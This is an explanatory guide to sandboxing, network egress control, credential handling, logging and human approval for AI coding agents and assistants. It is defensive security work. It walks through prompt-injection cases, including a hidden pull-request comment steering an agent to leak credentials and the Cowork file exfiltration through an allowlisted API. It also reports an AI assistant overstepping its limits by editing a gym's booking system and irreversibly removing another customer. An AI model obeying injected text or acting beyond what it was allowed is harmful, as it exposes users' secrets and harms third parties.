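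gVisor adds a kernel of its own, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. It handles most system calls itself, so code in the container has far less direct contact with the host. Anthropic uses gVisor containers on its own servers to run code for claude.ai, its chat service. NVIDIA prefers this arrangement to a fully shared kernel but considers its guarantees potentially weaker than a VM's. Programs that make many system calls tend to run slower under gVisor, and some do not run at all. It is also Linux software, which makes it more common on servers than on laptops.

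### Virtual machines and separate computers

Hostile code that takes over a VM's kernel controls only the VM and still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the laptop. The VM shares the laptop's processor and memory, usually its network connection, and any folder the user mounts.

A full VM takes longer to start than a sandboxed command and uses memory while it runs. NVIDIA finds that this overhead is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. MicroVMs, which are VMs stripped down to start quickly, reduce it further. Docker advertises that its sandboxes start in seconds. The other drawback, as with a container, is that somebody has to install the developer's tools in the VM.

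A separate computer shares no hardware with the developer's laptop, but the two may still share a local network and any accounts she signs in to on both. An old laptop would be enough, though she would have to move work between the machines, and she would lose much of the benefit if she signed in to her usual cloud account on the second one.

### The levels applied to the laptop

The table shows what an agent could do with the files on the example laptop. It assumes that the developer shares only the project folder, that everything the agent runs stays inside the boundary, that the boundary holds, and that she has not connected the agent to her browser.

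| Isolation | Project folder | Other projects | SSH key | Cloud credentials | Browser session data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change, though some is encrypted |
| Operating-system sandbox that limits writing | Read and change | Read | Read | Read | Read, though some is encrypted |
| Operating-system sandbox that also limits reading | Read and change | No access | No access | No access | No access |
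| Container, with or without gVisor | Read and change | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| VM | Read and change | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Separate computer | Read and change a copy | No access | No access | No access | No access |

The lower rows are nearly identical because a container and a VM expose the same files if the user mounts the same folder. The two differ in how hard they are to break out of. For this developer, restricting what a sandboxed command can read would probably help more than replacing a container with a VM.

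### Sandboxes that still permit reading

Many sandboxes limit writing much more tightly than reading. Claude Code's does so by default, and according to Vaughan, so does Codex's on Linux. Zed, a code editor with its own agent, also lets sandboxed terminal commands read most of the disk. One reason is that sandboxes often need files outside the project, such as the user's shell settings, to reproduce the developer's working environment, as NVIDIA notes.

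An attacker can use a copy of a cloud credential without changing the original. If the agent obeys the hidden comment in the pull request, it can run a command that opens the credentials file, which the sandbox allows, and the contents go to the model's provider as context. The network rules determine whether the contents also reach the attacker, but in Claude Code the rules for sandboxed commands do not apply to the built-in tool that fetches web pages.

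Anthropic therefore regards file limits and network limits as dependent on each other. A compromised agent with unrestricted network access could send out the SSH key, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to regain network access.

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to restrict network access, block writes outside the project and block changes to configuration files, but only recommends blocking reads outside the project. That ranking is reasonable for a machine with few secrets or very tight network rules, but it seems too lenient for the laptop in the example, where the cloud credentials are probably the most valuable thing on the disk. Claude Code has a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading the home folder outside the project, with some exceptions, and another that hides named credential files. It has no built-in list of such files, so anyone who relies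 on the second setting has to know where their credentials are.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, and it comes with a VM that the user does not have to configure. Anthropic reasoned that a developer can usually judge a shell command in a permission request, while an office worker should not have to. Cowork therefore needed a boundary that is always on and does not depend on the user's judgement.

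The user selects a folder to work in, and Cowork mounts it in the VM along with a folder of Claude settings. Code inside the VM can access nothing else on the computer. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords and keys. Anthropic offers three access modes for mounted files: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Read-only access is enough for summarising invoices. The no-delete mode would suit tidying a folder of drafts, and a similar limit would have protected the developer who approved the deletion of her only copy of a month's work. The user still needs a backup, because the no-delete mode may not stop an agent from overwriting a file with something worse.

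In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the VM, so no process outside could exempt a command from the VM's limits. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and a persuasive injection or a careless approval can lead to the wrong decision. Software outside the VM's kernel enforced two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, and those two would hold even if the agent gained full control of the VM.

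In this design, any failure while the VM was starting made the whole product unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM, so Claude can now reply to the user and help diagnose the fault when the VM crashes. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host.

Anthropic describes the effect on security as minimal, because the VM still controls which files and addresses the agent's code can reach. That is a fair description of the code, but the agent loop now runs on the host, where it handles the model's output and passes work to the VM, so a bug in it could do more harm than before. Anthropic's record gives some reason for concern, because the flaws across its products were in the parts it had built around the hypervisors and other standard components, which held up. The trade-off still seems reasonable for office workers, who may well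 switch to an agent with no VM if theirs freezes at startup.

### Default settings

The coding assistant GitHub Copilot is a useful comparison with Claude Code and Codex because its designers made different choices. GitHub released Copilot's local sandbox as a public preview for macOS, Linux and Windows in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). The details in the table come from GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* and the other harnesses' documentation. The Codex row describes the settings as of June 2026.

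| Harness | On by default | Where commands can write | What commands can read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Project and temporary folders | Nearly the whole computer | No sites at first; new ones need approval |
| Codex | Yes | Project and temporary folders | The whole disk on Linux, according to Vaughan | Off |
| Copilot's command-line program | No | Project and temporary folders, Git data, some caches | The project's repository and selected system and tool folders | Internet on, local network off |
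| OpenClaw | No | A separate sandbox folder | The container's own files | Off |

Codex is the only one of the four that isolates commands by default. It also recommends read-only mode in folders without version control, where the user would have no earlier versions to restore.

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Copilot have nearly opposite gaps. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can read the developer's cloud credentials but needs approval before it contacts a new site. In Copilot, a sandboxed command normally can't read the credentials, but it could send out the project's source code because internet access is open. A developer who reviews strangers' code would want to close the gap in whichever tool they use. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* also notes that turning on agent sandboxing in that editor does not block outbound connections, and cautions that the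 sandbox is not a VM, a boundary between user accounts or a replacement for endpoint security.

OpenClaw's container settings block access to the agent's normal workspace and the network, so many users will have to loosen them before the agent can do much. OpenClaw describes the arrangement as "not a perfect security boundary", and its gateway, the program that receives messages and directs the agent, stays on the host. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four agents of this type. They rated sandboxing as partial in OpenClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot, a rating that includes protections the user has to configure. They rated it as complete only in NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent inside a sandbox.

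A sandbox may not be active even when the user has turned it on. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may also ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The user decides in manual mode, but a classifier decides in auto mode, which is now the usual starting mode. The user can set Claude Code to refuse to start without its sandbox and to ignore requests to run commands outside it. Copilot also offers to run blocked commands outside its sandbox, and one of the choices turns the sandbox off for the rest of the session. Both companies document ways to check whether the sandbox is active, which seems worth doing before opening a stranger's code.

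### What the guidance asks for

Microsoft gives the strictest advice. In February 2026 it judged OpenClaw unsuitable for a standard personal or work computer. It advises organisations that need to evaluate OpenClaw to use a dedicated VM or a device that nobody uses for daily work. They should give the agent its own accounts and no sensitive data, and rebuild the environment regularly and at any sign of odd behaviour.

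OpenClaw's record offers some support for this caution. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 published vulnerabilities between its release and May 2026, five of them critical. Popular open-source projects attract more scrutiny, so the count is not a direct measure of danger. Microsoft advises caution mainly because the agent reads untrusted text and runs third-party code while holding lasting credentials.

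The joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate recommends segmentation, separating an agent from other systems so that a compromise is less likely to spread. For MCP, the NSA asks organisations to isolate each tool separately, using features such as AppContainers on Windows or seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux on Linux, and to explicitly deny access to any files or internal networks that a server does not need.

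Running the whole agent in one VM does not protect its tools from each other. A tool that checks the weather, for example, could read the token of a tool that posts code comments. Giving each tool its own sandbox addresses this, but it would not separate the tools fully, because all their results enter the same model context, where text from one can influence how the agent uses the next. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation between tools in any of the four agents.

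### People with one computer

Much of this advice appears to be written for organisations with spare machines and staff to run them. An individual might reasonably object that it is impractical, and one of OpenAI's decisions supports that objection. According to InfoQ, OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox, which provides a disposable VM, because Codex needed direct access to the developer's tools and repositories, and because some editions of Windows do not include the feature.

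The objection is strong against buying a second computer but weaker against using a VM, which Microsoft also accepts and which runs on the computer the person already has. Cowork includes one. Docker's sandboxes are free, and Docker lists Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw among the agents they run. The developer would have to install her project's tools in the VM, and a laptop with little memory might run slowly. But she could keep the lighter sandbox for her own code and start the VM only when a stranger sends a pull request.

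A second user account on the same laptop is an even lighter option. NVIDIA recommends running the agent's functions under their own user where possible. The operating system then protects files that are private to the developer's main account, although the agent still shares the kernel and the installed programs. Developers who are willing to send their code to a provider can also use cloud sessions.

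Microsoft's advice to use separate accounts and no sensitive data is harder to follow. A personal assistant is useful because it reads its owner's mail and calendar, and a VM doesn't protect an account that the owner has connected to the agent inside it. With those restrictions on accounts and data, OpenClaw would be fairly safe to test but of limited use as an assistant. The objection that isolation makes an agent less useful is therefore weak for coding agents, which can do most of their work in one folder, but fairly strong for personal assistants. Users of personal assistants depend more on limiting what each account permits and on approving consequential actions.

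### Damage inside the shared folder

Anthropic warns that an agent can still modify the code in any project folder that the user mounts as writable. The agent could delete unfinished work by mistake, or an attacker could use it to sabotage the code, for example by adding a delay like the five-minute one in NVIDIA's test. Read access is also a risk because project folders often contain files with access tokens.

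Giving the agent its own copy of the repository is safer. Docker offers a mode that mounts the developer's repository as read-only and has the agent work on a clone. The developer can then examine the changes before bringing any into her own copy. This protects her files from accidental deletion, but she still has to notice any harmful changes during her review.

Users who prefer to let the agent edit the real folder depend on version control. OpenAI advises committing before delegating a task and making frequent small commits during it. Codex's sandbox makes the folder that holds the project's Git history read-only, which protects earlier versions from sandboxed commands. Copilot's sandbox leaves that folder writable, which makes it easier for the agent to commit its own work but exposes the history to damage. A recent copy on the code host is therefore a useful safeguard.

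Research in 2026 also found failures in which trusted programs on the host acted on files that an isolated agent had written. Claude Code and Codex reduce this risk by denying sandboxed commands write access to certain settings files, even inside the project. NVIDIA recommends that the harness refuse such changes even when the user approves them, so that only a person editing the file by hand can make them. A container or VM with a writable project folder does not add this protection by itself. After an unattended run, Anthropic advises reviewing the paths the agent could write to.

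### What security software on the host cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on a work computer for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor activity inside its VM. The VM appears on the host only as a single hypervisor process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

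An operating-system sandbox has less of this problem because its commands run as ordinary processes on the host. The same is largely true of a container that runs directly on Linux. A VM provides a stronger boundary, but the company can no longer see what happens inside it. The software that blocked the malicious package in Forever Security's Downloads case would probably have missed the installation inside a VM. The malware would have had much less to steal there, but it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

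A company can put monitoring inside the VM. Microsoft recommends enrolling the machines that run agents in its own endpoint product and applying stricter policies to them. This works better for a VM the company builds itself than for a sealed one that ships inside a vendor's product.

An individual with ordinary antivirus software has the same problem on a smaller scale, and regularly replacing the VM is probably the more realistic remedy. NVIDIA suggests either creating a new environment for each task or destroying and rebuilding a longer-lived VM on a schedule, such as weekly. This removes whatever has accumulated inside, including old credentials and code from earlier projects, but not anything the agent has written to a folder on the host.

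## Limiting network access and credentials, and recovering from a compromise

Anthropic warns that an agent with outgoing network access can still leak whatever it can read, however it is isolated. Even a VM with only the project folder contains the company's source code and any access tokens left in that folder. Preventing theft therefore also requires limiting where the agent can send data and which credentials it can use.

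### Three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. In the pull request review, the cloud credentials are the private data, the stranger's hidden comment is the untrusted content, and the laptop's internet connection is the way to send the data out. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails even if the model obeys the comment.

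| Condition removed | How the developer could do it | Result | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Review a public project in a VM that holds a copy of the code and no credentials | The agent finds nothing secret to send | Tests that need the company's database or private libraries |
| Untrusted content | Read strangers' changes herself and use the agent only on code she trusts | The comment never reaches the model | The agent's help with the review |
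| A way out | Block every connection except the one to the model's provider | The agent reads the credentials but can't send them to the attacker | Web lookups, new packages and posting comments |

The first option is easy for an open-source project, whose code is already public. The code in a company's private repository is worth stealing, so the network limits matter more there. Untrusted content is the hardest to remove, because even the developer's own project contains libraries that other people wrote.

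She also has to check for the three conditions across everything she has connected to the agent. Willison points out that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. He also gives the example of a single GitHub MCP server that met all three conditions because it could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests.

An agent that cannot send data out can still delete files. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes a broader principle, the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. A personal assistant that reads and answers its owner's mail does all three. McKerchar accepts that the most useful agents usually do all three, and advises planning for the model to follow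 an attacker's instructions at some point. Most well-known examples of such attacks are still research demonstrations, but McKerchar cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026.

### How egress control works

Egress control deals with the way out. The safest version starts with no network access and adds only what the task needs. Anthropic documents how Claude Code's sandbox does this for shell commands:

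1. The operating system takes away the command's direct route to the network. On Linux, the command runs in a network space with no outside connection. On a Mac, Seatbelt by default blocks connections other than the one to Claude Code's proxy.
2. The proxy runs on the laptop, outside the sandbox. It compares the name of each requested site with a list of allowed domains, which starts empty, and a list of denied ones.
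3. If the site is on neither list, the user decides in manual mode, and can allow it for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude names the sites that a command needs and a classifier reviews them along with the command. Its approval covers that one command. A stricter setting refuses unlisted sites without asking anybody.
4. The proxy looks up the address behind an allowed name and refuses the connection if the name leads only back to the laptop or to certain other local addresses.

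A program that ignores the proxy gets no connection at all, so a badly behaved tool fails instead of slipping past the list.

Codex starts with network access off. According to OpenAI, a user who turns it on gets unrestricted access unless they also turn on a separate proxy feature. With both on, commands can reach only destinations that the user's rules allow, and a rule that denies a site overrides one that allows it. For Codex's cloud environments, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an allow list that covers types of request as well as domains. Allowing only requests that fetch data would stop ordinary uploads, though Willison notes that even a request to load an image can carry stolen information out.

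The cloud version of Codex also installs a project's packages in a setup phase with network access, and then runs the agent offline by default. The developer could do something similar on her laptop by downloading the pull request and installing its packages first, then blocking all network access except to the model's provider before the agent starts. She would preferably do all of this inside a VM, because installing a package can run its author's code.

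### Where an allow list falls short

By default, the proxies in Claude Code and Docker's sandboxes check the site's name but not the encrypted contents of the traffic. Anthropic and Docker warn that a program may be able to hide its real destination from this check. They also advise caution with broad domains such as github.com, where anyone can open an account. If the developer allows that domain so the agent can fetch her project, she may also be allowing it to send data to an attacker's project there.

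A proxy that decrypts traffic can inspect more of it, but the agent's environment must trust the proxy's certificate. McKerchar warns that such interception can be expensive and that network controls often fail in ways that are hard to debug.

Some tools bypass the list, including Claude Code's web-fetching tool and MCP servers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* reports that Cowork's web search and fetch tools also bypass its egress controls, and recommends turning web search off unless the task needs it. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it less likely to encounter a recently planted instruction, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

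The user can close these gaps by putting the whole harness in a container or VM whose only connection is to a proxy on the host. Anthropic describes a setup in which the container has no network interface and every request has to pass through the proxy.

Strict lists also make agents less useful. An agent can't research a topic if it can reach only six sites, and someone has to update the list for each new service. McKerchar suggests that companies first record where their agents connect, then build the list from that record and set alerts for large uploads and newly registered domains. The approach is practical, but any malicious site an agent connects to during the recording period could end up on the list.

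### Files that left through an approved address

Claude Cowork's VM allowed outgoing traffic only to specific domains. One was the address of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models, because Cowork cannot work without it. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) credits the security company PromptArmor with discovering in January 2026 that files could be sent out through that address.

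In Anthropic's account, a malicious file in the user's work folder carried hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The VM's isolation worked as designed, but the proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist.

Anthropic had thought of the allow list as a filter on destinations. It now thinks the list is better described as a grant of capabilities, because allowing an address allows every function reachable there. In this case, those functions included uploading files to any Anthropic account.

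The fix was another proxy, inside the VM, that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. It allows only requests that carry the token issued to that VM for the session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The proxy has to be inside the VM because the servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But this means an attacker who had taken full control of the VM might be able to defeat the check.

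This fix works because each Cowork session has only one legitimate token for the service. Docker's proxy may give similar protection for the services it manages, since it replaces the login details on each request with the user's own. An upload would then go to the user's account, whatever key the attacker had supplied. Most entries on a typical allow list have no such check. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* finds several routes for data theft in the preset list that OpenAI offers for Codex's cloud environments. Before adding an address, the developer therefore needs to know what a stranger with an account there could receive, as well as whether she trusts the company that owns it.

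### Keeping credentials outside the agent's environment

Anthropic, OpenAI and Docker recommend much the same arrangement for credentials, in which a proxy outside the agent's environment adds them to requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains it in the most detail. The developer stores her code-host token in the laptop's keychain, and programs in the sandbox receive only a placeholder, which is of no value to an attacker who steals it. When one of these programs sends a request to the code host, the proxy identifies the domain, adds the real token to the request and forwards it.

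Docker forwards SSH signing requests to a program on the host, so code in the sandbox can get data signed but can't read or copy the private key.

Docker's arrangement has exceptions worth checking. A stored secret is available to every new sandbox unless the user limits it to one. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker stores secrets in a file protected only by file permissions. Some add-on packages also put the real login token inside the sandbox.

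Claude Code can substitute placeholders too, but only with an experimental setting that lets its proxy decrypt traffic. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks access to a protected credential file instead of substituting a placeholder, so tools that log in with that file stop working. The user should name the sites that may receive each credential, because otherwise the proxy will supply it to every site on the allow list.

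Sometimes a credential has to be inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* acknowledges that code written by the agent can read the key that connects the agent's environment to OpenAI's service. OpenAI limits the damage by making that key useless for anything else. Cowork leaves the user's credentials on the host and gives the VM a single-session token with reduced rights, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

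### Separate accounts and short-lived tokens

Microsoft advises giving an agent its own accounts, tokens and data sets. The joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing permanent secrets with ones that expire when the job ends, and granting extra rights only for the task that needs them.

On the code host, the developer could create an account for the agent and give it a token that can only read one repository and expires that evening. A thief who obtained the token could read that repository for a few hours. The developer could also cancel the token on suspicion alone, without losing her own access. If the agent used her own token, she might hesitate to cancel it because that would interrupt her work.

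McKerchar reports that support for short-lived tokens is patchy across services, which leaves many teams relying on permanent keys. A personal assistant usually has to work in its owner's mailbox, but letting it read mail without sending any would at least remove one way for data to leak. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and suspects the answer is a blend of the two.

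### Credentials the agent can use but not read

Hiding a token from the agent keeps it safe from theft, but the agent can still do everything the token permits. If the developer's token permits deleting branches, an attacker's comment could lead the agent to delete them, and the proxy would add valid credentials to each request.

The joint guidance calls this pattern a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer rights manipulates into acting for them. In its example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Similarly, the author of the hostile pull request has no access to the company's private code but can write to an agent that does.

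When the agent finishes its review, it posts comments on the pull request, where the stranger can read them. Permission to comment therefore lets the agent send data directly to an attacker, through an approved address and with a legitimate credential. A narrower token can't fix this if posting comments is part of the agent's job. The developer could instead have the agent write its comments to a file, then check and post them herself, so that the agent needs only a read-only token.

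McKerchar proposes "sealed tools" for the most sensitive services. The agent chooses a named tool and fills in its parameters. A separate process holds the credential, builds the request in a fixed form and returns only the result, so the agent can't change the address or redirect a credential to an attacker's server. The agent can perform only operations that somebody has defined in advance. McKerchar found no project that offers the full arrangement and suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive connections. Even a sealed tool can't verify that the amount of a payment or the text of a comment is what the user wanted.

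### What to log

When someone misuses a stolen token, the service's log shows a valid credential, a permitted action and a successful result. Microsoft says such activity often resembles legitimate automation. The joint guidance adds that monitoring tools are typically tuned to recognise normal behaviour, which makes an impostor with a trusted agent's identity hard to spot. Agents also normally work quickly and at odd hours, so speed and timing are weaker signs of compromise for an agent than for a person.

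McKerchar recommends recording these details for every tool call:

- the identity that made the call, and the time
- the tool, its parameters with any secrets removed, and the system it contacted
- details of the response, and whether the call succeeded

The joint guidance also recommends keeping records of prompts, the agent's use of memory, the information it retrieves, and changes to identities and privileges. Codex can export much of this, including whether a user or a configuration rule approved each tool call. The export is off by default, and when it is on, Codex leaves out the text of prompts unless the user chooses to include it.

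OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses these logs when its endpoint software flags something unusual. The logs show the original request, tool activity, approvals and any network decisions. An AI triage agent reads them first, and the security team then decides whether the event was expected behaviour, an honest mistake or something worse. The logs may contain an attacker's text, so the triage agent is exposed to prompt injection, like the Slack-reading agents in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

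Comparing the cloud provider's log with the harness's log can reveal a stolen token that neither would reveal alone. If the provider recorded a request and the harness recorded no matching tool call, somebody else may hold the token. The comparison is much easier if the agent has its own account, because the developer's normal work is not mixed in with the agent's requests. It fails when the attacker acts through the agent, because the two logs will match. In that case the investigator needs to know what the agent read just before the call.

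Logs are useful only if the agent can't change them. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent with broad write access that installs security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The guidance recommends denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person reviews it.

Claude Code stores its transcripts on the laptop, in the developer's home folder. The sandbox stops commands from writing to most of the folder that holds them, but a command outside the sandbox could edit them. Records that the code host or cloud provider keeps are safer, provided the agent's token can't administer the account. If the agent runs in a VM, a log written by a proxy on the host machine is also safer.

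Logs can also leak secrets. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* says that Hermes removes text that looks like a key or password from tool output before it enters the logs or the model's context. The filter relies on recognising patterns, so it will probably miss some secrets.

### Preparing for a compromise

Microsoft assumes that an agent that browses the web and installs extensions will eventually process something malicious, so it plans for recovery as well as prevention. Its baseline for OpenClaw includes isolating the agent, using only non-sensitive data, and regularly rebuilding the agent and changing its credentials. It also includes reviewing the agent's saved instructions for rules the user did not add, sources it has started to trust, and changes in its behavior between sessions.

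OpenClaw users can back up only the folder with the agent's working state, which leaves out credentials, or the larger folder around it, which includes tokens. The full backup is quicker to restore, but its tokens make it worth stealing, and restoring it can bring back credentials that an attacker already has. The smaller backup seems the better default for most people, who would need new tokens after a compromise anyway. Microsoft described these folders in February 2026, so users should check that the layout is still current.

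If an attacker plants an instruction in the agent's memory, every later backup will contain it. The developer therefore needs several dated copies and should read the saved instructions in a copy before restoring it.

Hermes has a smaller recovery feature for everyday mistakes. If the user turns it on, Hermes takes a snapshot of the project before destructive operations and can restore a single file or the whole folder. Nous Research describes some of Hermes's other protections as a guardrail against an honest agent that gets something wrong. The snapshots seem to have the same limit, because they are in the user's home folder, where a hostile program running under the same account could delete them.

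### Recovering afterwards

Microsoft advises companies to prepare procedures for isolating the machine, changing credentials, reviewing what outside apps may access, and examining the agent's workspace. For the developer, a sensible order would be:

1. Stop the agent, disconnect its environment from the network, and keep a copy of the logs and the workspace.
2. Revoke the agent's tokens from a different, clean device. Rebuilding a VM does not cancel a token that the attacker has already copied.
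3. Check the connected accounts for apps nobody remembers authorising, since their access may outlast a password change. Check the agent for new scheduled tasks and permanently approved tools as well. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that an injection which creates a scheduled task in Cowork can run every night until somebody notices.
4. Rebuild the environment from a clean source and restore a backup from before the compromise.
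5. Issue new credentials, with narrower rights if the old ones allowed more than the task needed.

The amount of recovery work depends on what the agent could reach. If it ran in a VM with a one-day token for a single repository, the developer revokes the token, deletes the VM and checks any changes she accepted from it. If it ran without restrictions under her own account, she has to replace the SSH key and the cloud credentials, sign out of every browser session, and probably reinstall the operating system, because she can't be sure what else the attacker changed. She also has to check the company's servers for anything the attacker did there before she revoked the credentials. None of these steps brings back data the attacker has already taken, so if the project folder held customer records, her employer needs to know at once.

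## Which actions need human approval and how harnesses ask for it

If the developer's token lets the agent push code, neither a VM nor a proxy can distinguish a push she wants from one she doesn't. Human approval adds that check by having the harness hold the action until a person has reviewed it.

### What the guidance asks for

The joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an action needs approval. An agent that is following an attacker's instructions is unlikely to ask for approval. Even an uncompromised agent is a poor judge of when it needs approval. OpenAI observes that because the main agent is optimised to finish the user's task, it may come to treat an approval boundary as something to get around.

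Under the guidance, organisations should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but it gives no scale. A workable reading is that impact is the harm the action does if it is wrong, likelihood is the chance that it will be wrong, and reversibility is whether anyone can restore the earlier state.

High-impact actions and requests to delete logs need a person's approval first. The guidance lists system resets, the deletion of critical records and outbound network connections as actions where an error can have serious consequences. Agents connect to the network constantly, so a prompt for every connection would be unusable. A prompt for each new destination is more practical. OpenAI does roughly this in its own use of Codex, allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar domains.

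On a personal computer, an agent should also stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and an agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move on to higher-risk work on its own.

### The gym booking

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarises an ABC News report on a case from August 2026, in which an AI assistant was reserving gym classes for its user. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

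The agency treats this as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. It advises people to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when other users or third-party services may be involved.

Booking a gym class is a nearly harmless task, but removing another customer from the class deserved a much higher risk rating, because a stranger bore the loss and the agent couldn't undo it. Harnesses therefore need to classify individual actions rather than whole tasks. User approval would not have justified the removal, since the user had no right to give away another customer's place. The agent should have refused whatever the user said.

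### How a permission system reaches a decision

UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides, reduces every permission system to two questions: what the agent can touch, and when it must ask. A sandbox answers the first. The harness answers the second, largely by comparing each tool call with rules that the user or an administrator has written. Anthropic lists six steps for programs built with its software development kit:

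1. Hooks inspect the call and can block it.
2. A matching deny rule blocks it.
3. A matching ask rule sends it to the user.
4. The permission mode may approve it.
5. A matching allow rule approves it.
6. Anything left over goes to the user.

Anthropic's Claude Code applies deny, ask and allow rules in that same order, and a more specific rule gets no priority. If the developer denies every command of her cloud provider's tool but allows the one that lists files, Claude Code still blocks the file-listing command along with the rest.

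The harness enforces these rules whether or not the model cooperates. Writing "never push" in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md influences what Claude attempts, but it does not change what Claude Code permits. Auto mode's classifier takes account of a boundary the user states in conversation, but it rereads the boundary from the transcript each time, so the boundary can disappear when the harness summarises older messages. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

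When a line contains several commands, Claude Code splits it and runs it without asking for approval only if every command qualifies to run that way. A single command that matches a deny or ask rule triggers that rule. Claude Code also asks when it can't parse a command. Anthropic cautions that these rules are not a security boundary around a program, because they compare text and the same program can be started in other ways.

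Codex has command rules too, but accounts conflict on which rule applies when several match. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, writes that the first matching rule wins. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *How do you guys work with Codex in auto-approval mode?* reports that the most restrictive rule wins. The same post, citing OpenAI's documentation, says that an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. If so, a broad allow rule would remove both the sandbox and the approval prompt for every command it matches. Codex includes a command for testing rules, which seems worth using before relying on either account.

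### How long an answer lasts

When Claude Code needs permission to run the tests, it shows a short description and the exact command. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for commands of the same form, or refuse. Some prompts also offer a switch to auto mode. The user can attach a note to a one-time approval or a refusal. If the user gives a reason for refusing, the agent can continue with that reason in its context. In the main conversation, a refusal without a reason stops the turn.

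According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, choosing "don't ask again" approves a shell command permanently within a project, but approves file edits only until the session ends. Hermes, the open-source harness from Nous Research, offers four answers: once, for the session, always, and deny. According to Nous Research's *Security*, Hermes denies a request if the user doesn't answer within a time limit, which is five minutes by default. Choosing "always" adds the pattern to a list that applies to all future sessions. If the user later deletes a pattern from the list, it can stay approved in a running session until Hermes restarts.

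The joint guidance warns about stale permissions, which a system grants once and an attacker exploits later. The developer can create one without noticing if she permanently allows the test command while working on her own code. The rule covers the whole repository, so it still applies a week later when the agent runs the tests on a stranger's pull request, whereas an approval limited to the session would have expired.

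Hermes can search past approvals and suggest additions to the permanent list. It never suggests recursive deletion or other destructive classes of action, however often the user has approved them. This limit is sensible because earlier correct deletions are little evidence that the next one is safe.

### Claude Code, Codex and Hermes compared

The three harnesses differ most in when they ask for approval. In manual mode, Claude Code asks unless it recognises an action as harmless or a rule allows it. Codex asks when an action would reach outside its sandbox. Hermes asks when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns. The table draws on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and newer documentation, OpenAI's documentation and *权限* (a Chinese edition of its permissions guide), and Nous Research's documentation.

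| Harness and mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual | Reading in the project and read-only commands | Asks |
| Claude Code, accept edits | The same, plus edits and common file commands in the project, including deletion | Asks |
| Claude Code, plan | Reading, plus commands the classifier approves where auto mode is available | Holds edits until the user approves the plan |
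| Claude Code, auto (usual start) | Reading, most edits in the project, and whatever the classifier approves | Blocks, and asks after repeated blocks |
| Claude Code, don't ask | What manual mode allows, plus pre-approved tools | Refuses |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Asks or refuses in a few cases |
| Codex, ask for approval (default) | Reading, and edits and commands inside the sandbox | Asks |
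| Codex, auto-review | The same | Sends eligible requests to a reviewer agent |
| Codex, never ask | Whatever the sandbox permits | Works within the limits |
| Codex, full access | Everything, with no sandbox | Nothing is left to ask about |
| Hermes, smart (default) | Commands that match no dangerous pattern, and matches a second model rates as low-risk | Refuses the clearly dangerous and asks about the uncertain |
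| Hermes, manual | Commands that match no dangerous pattern | Asks |
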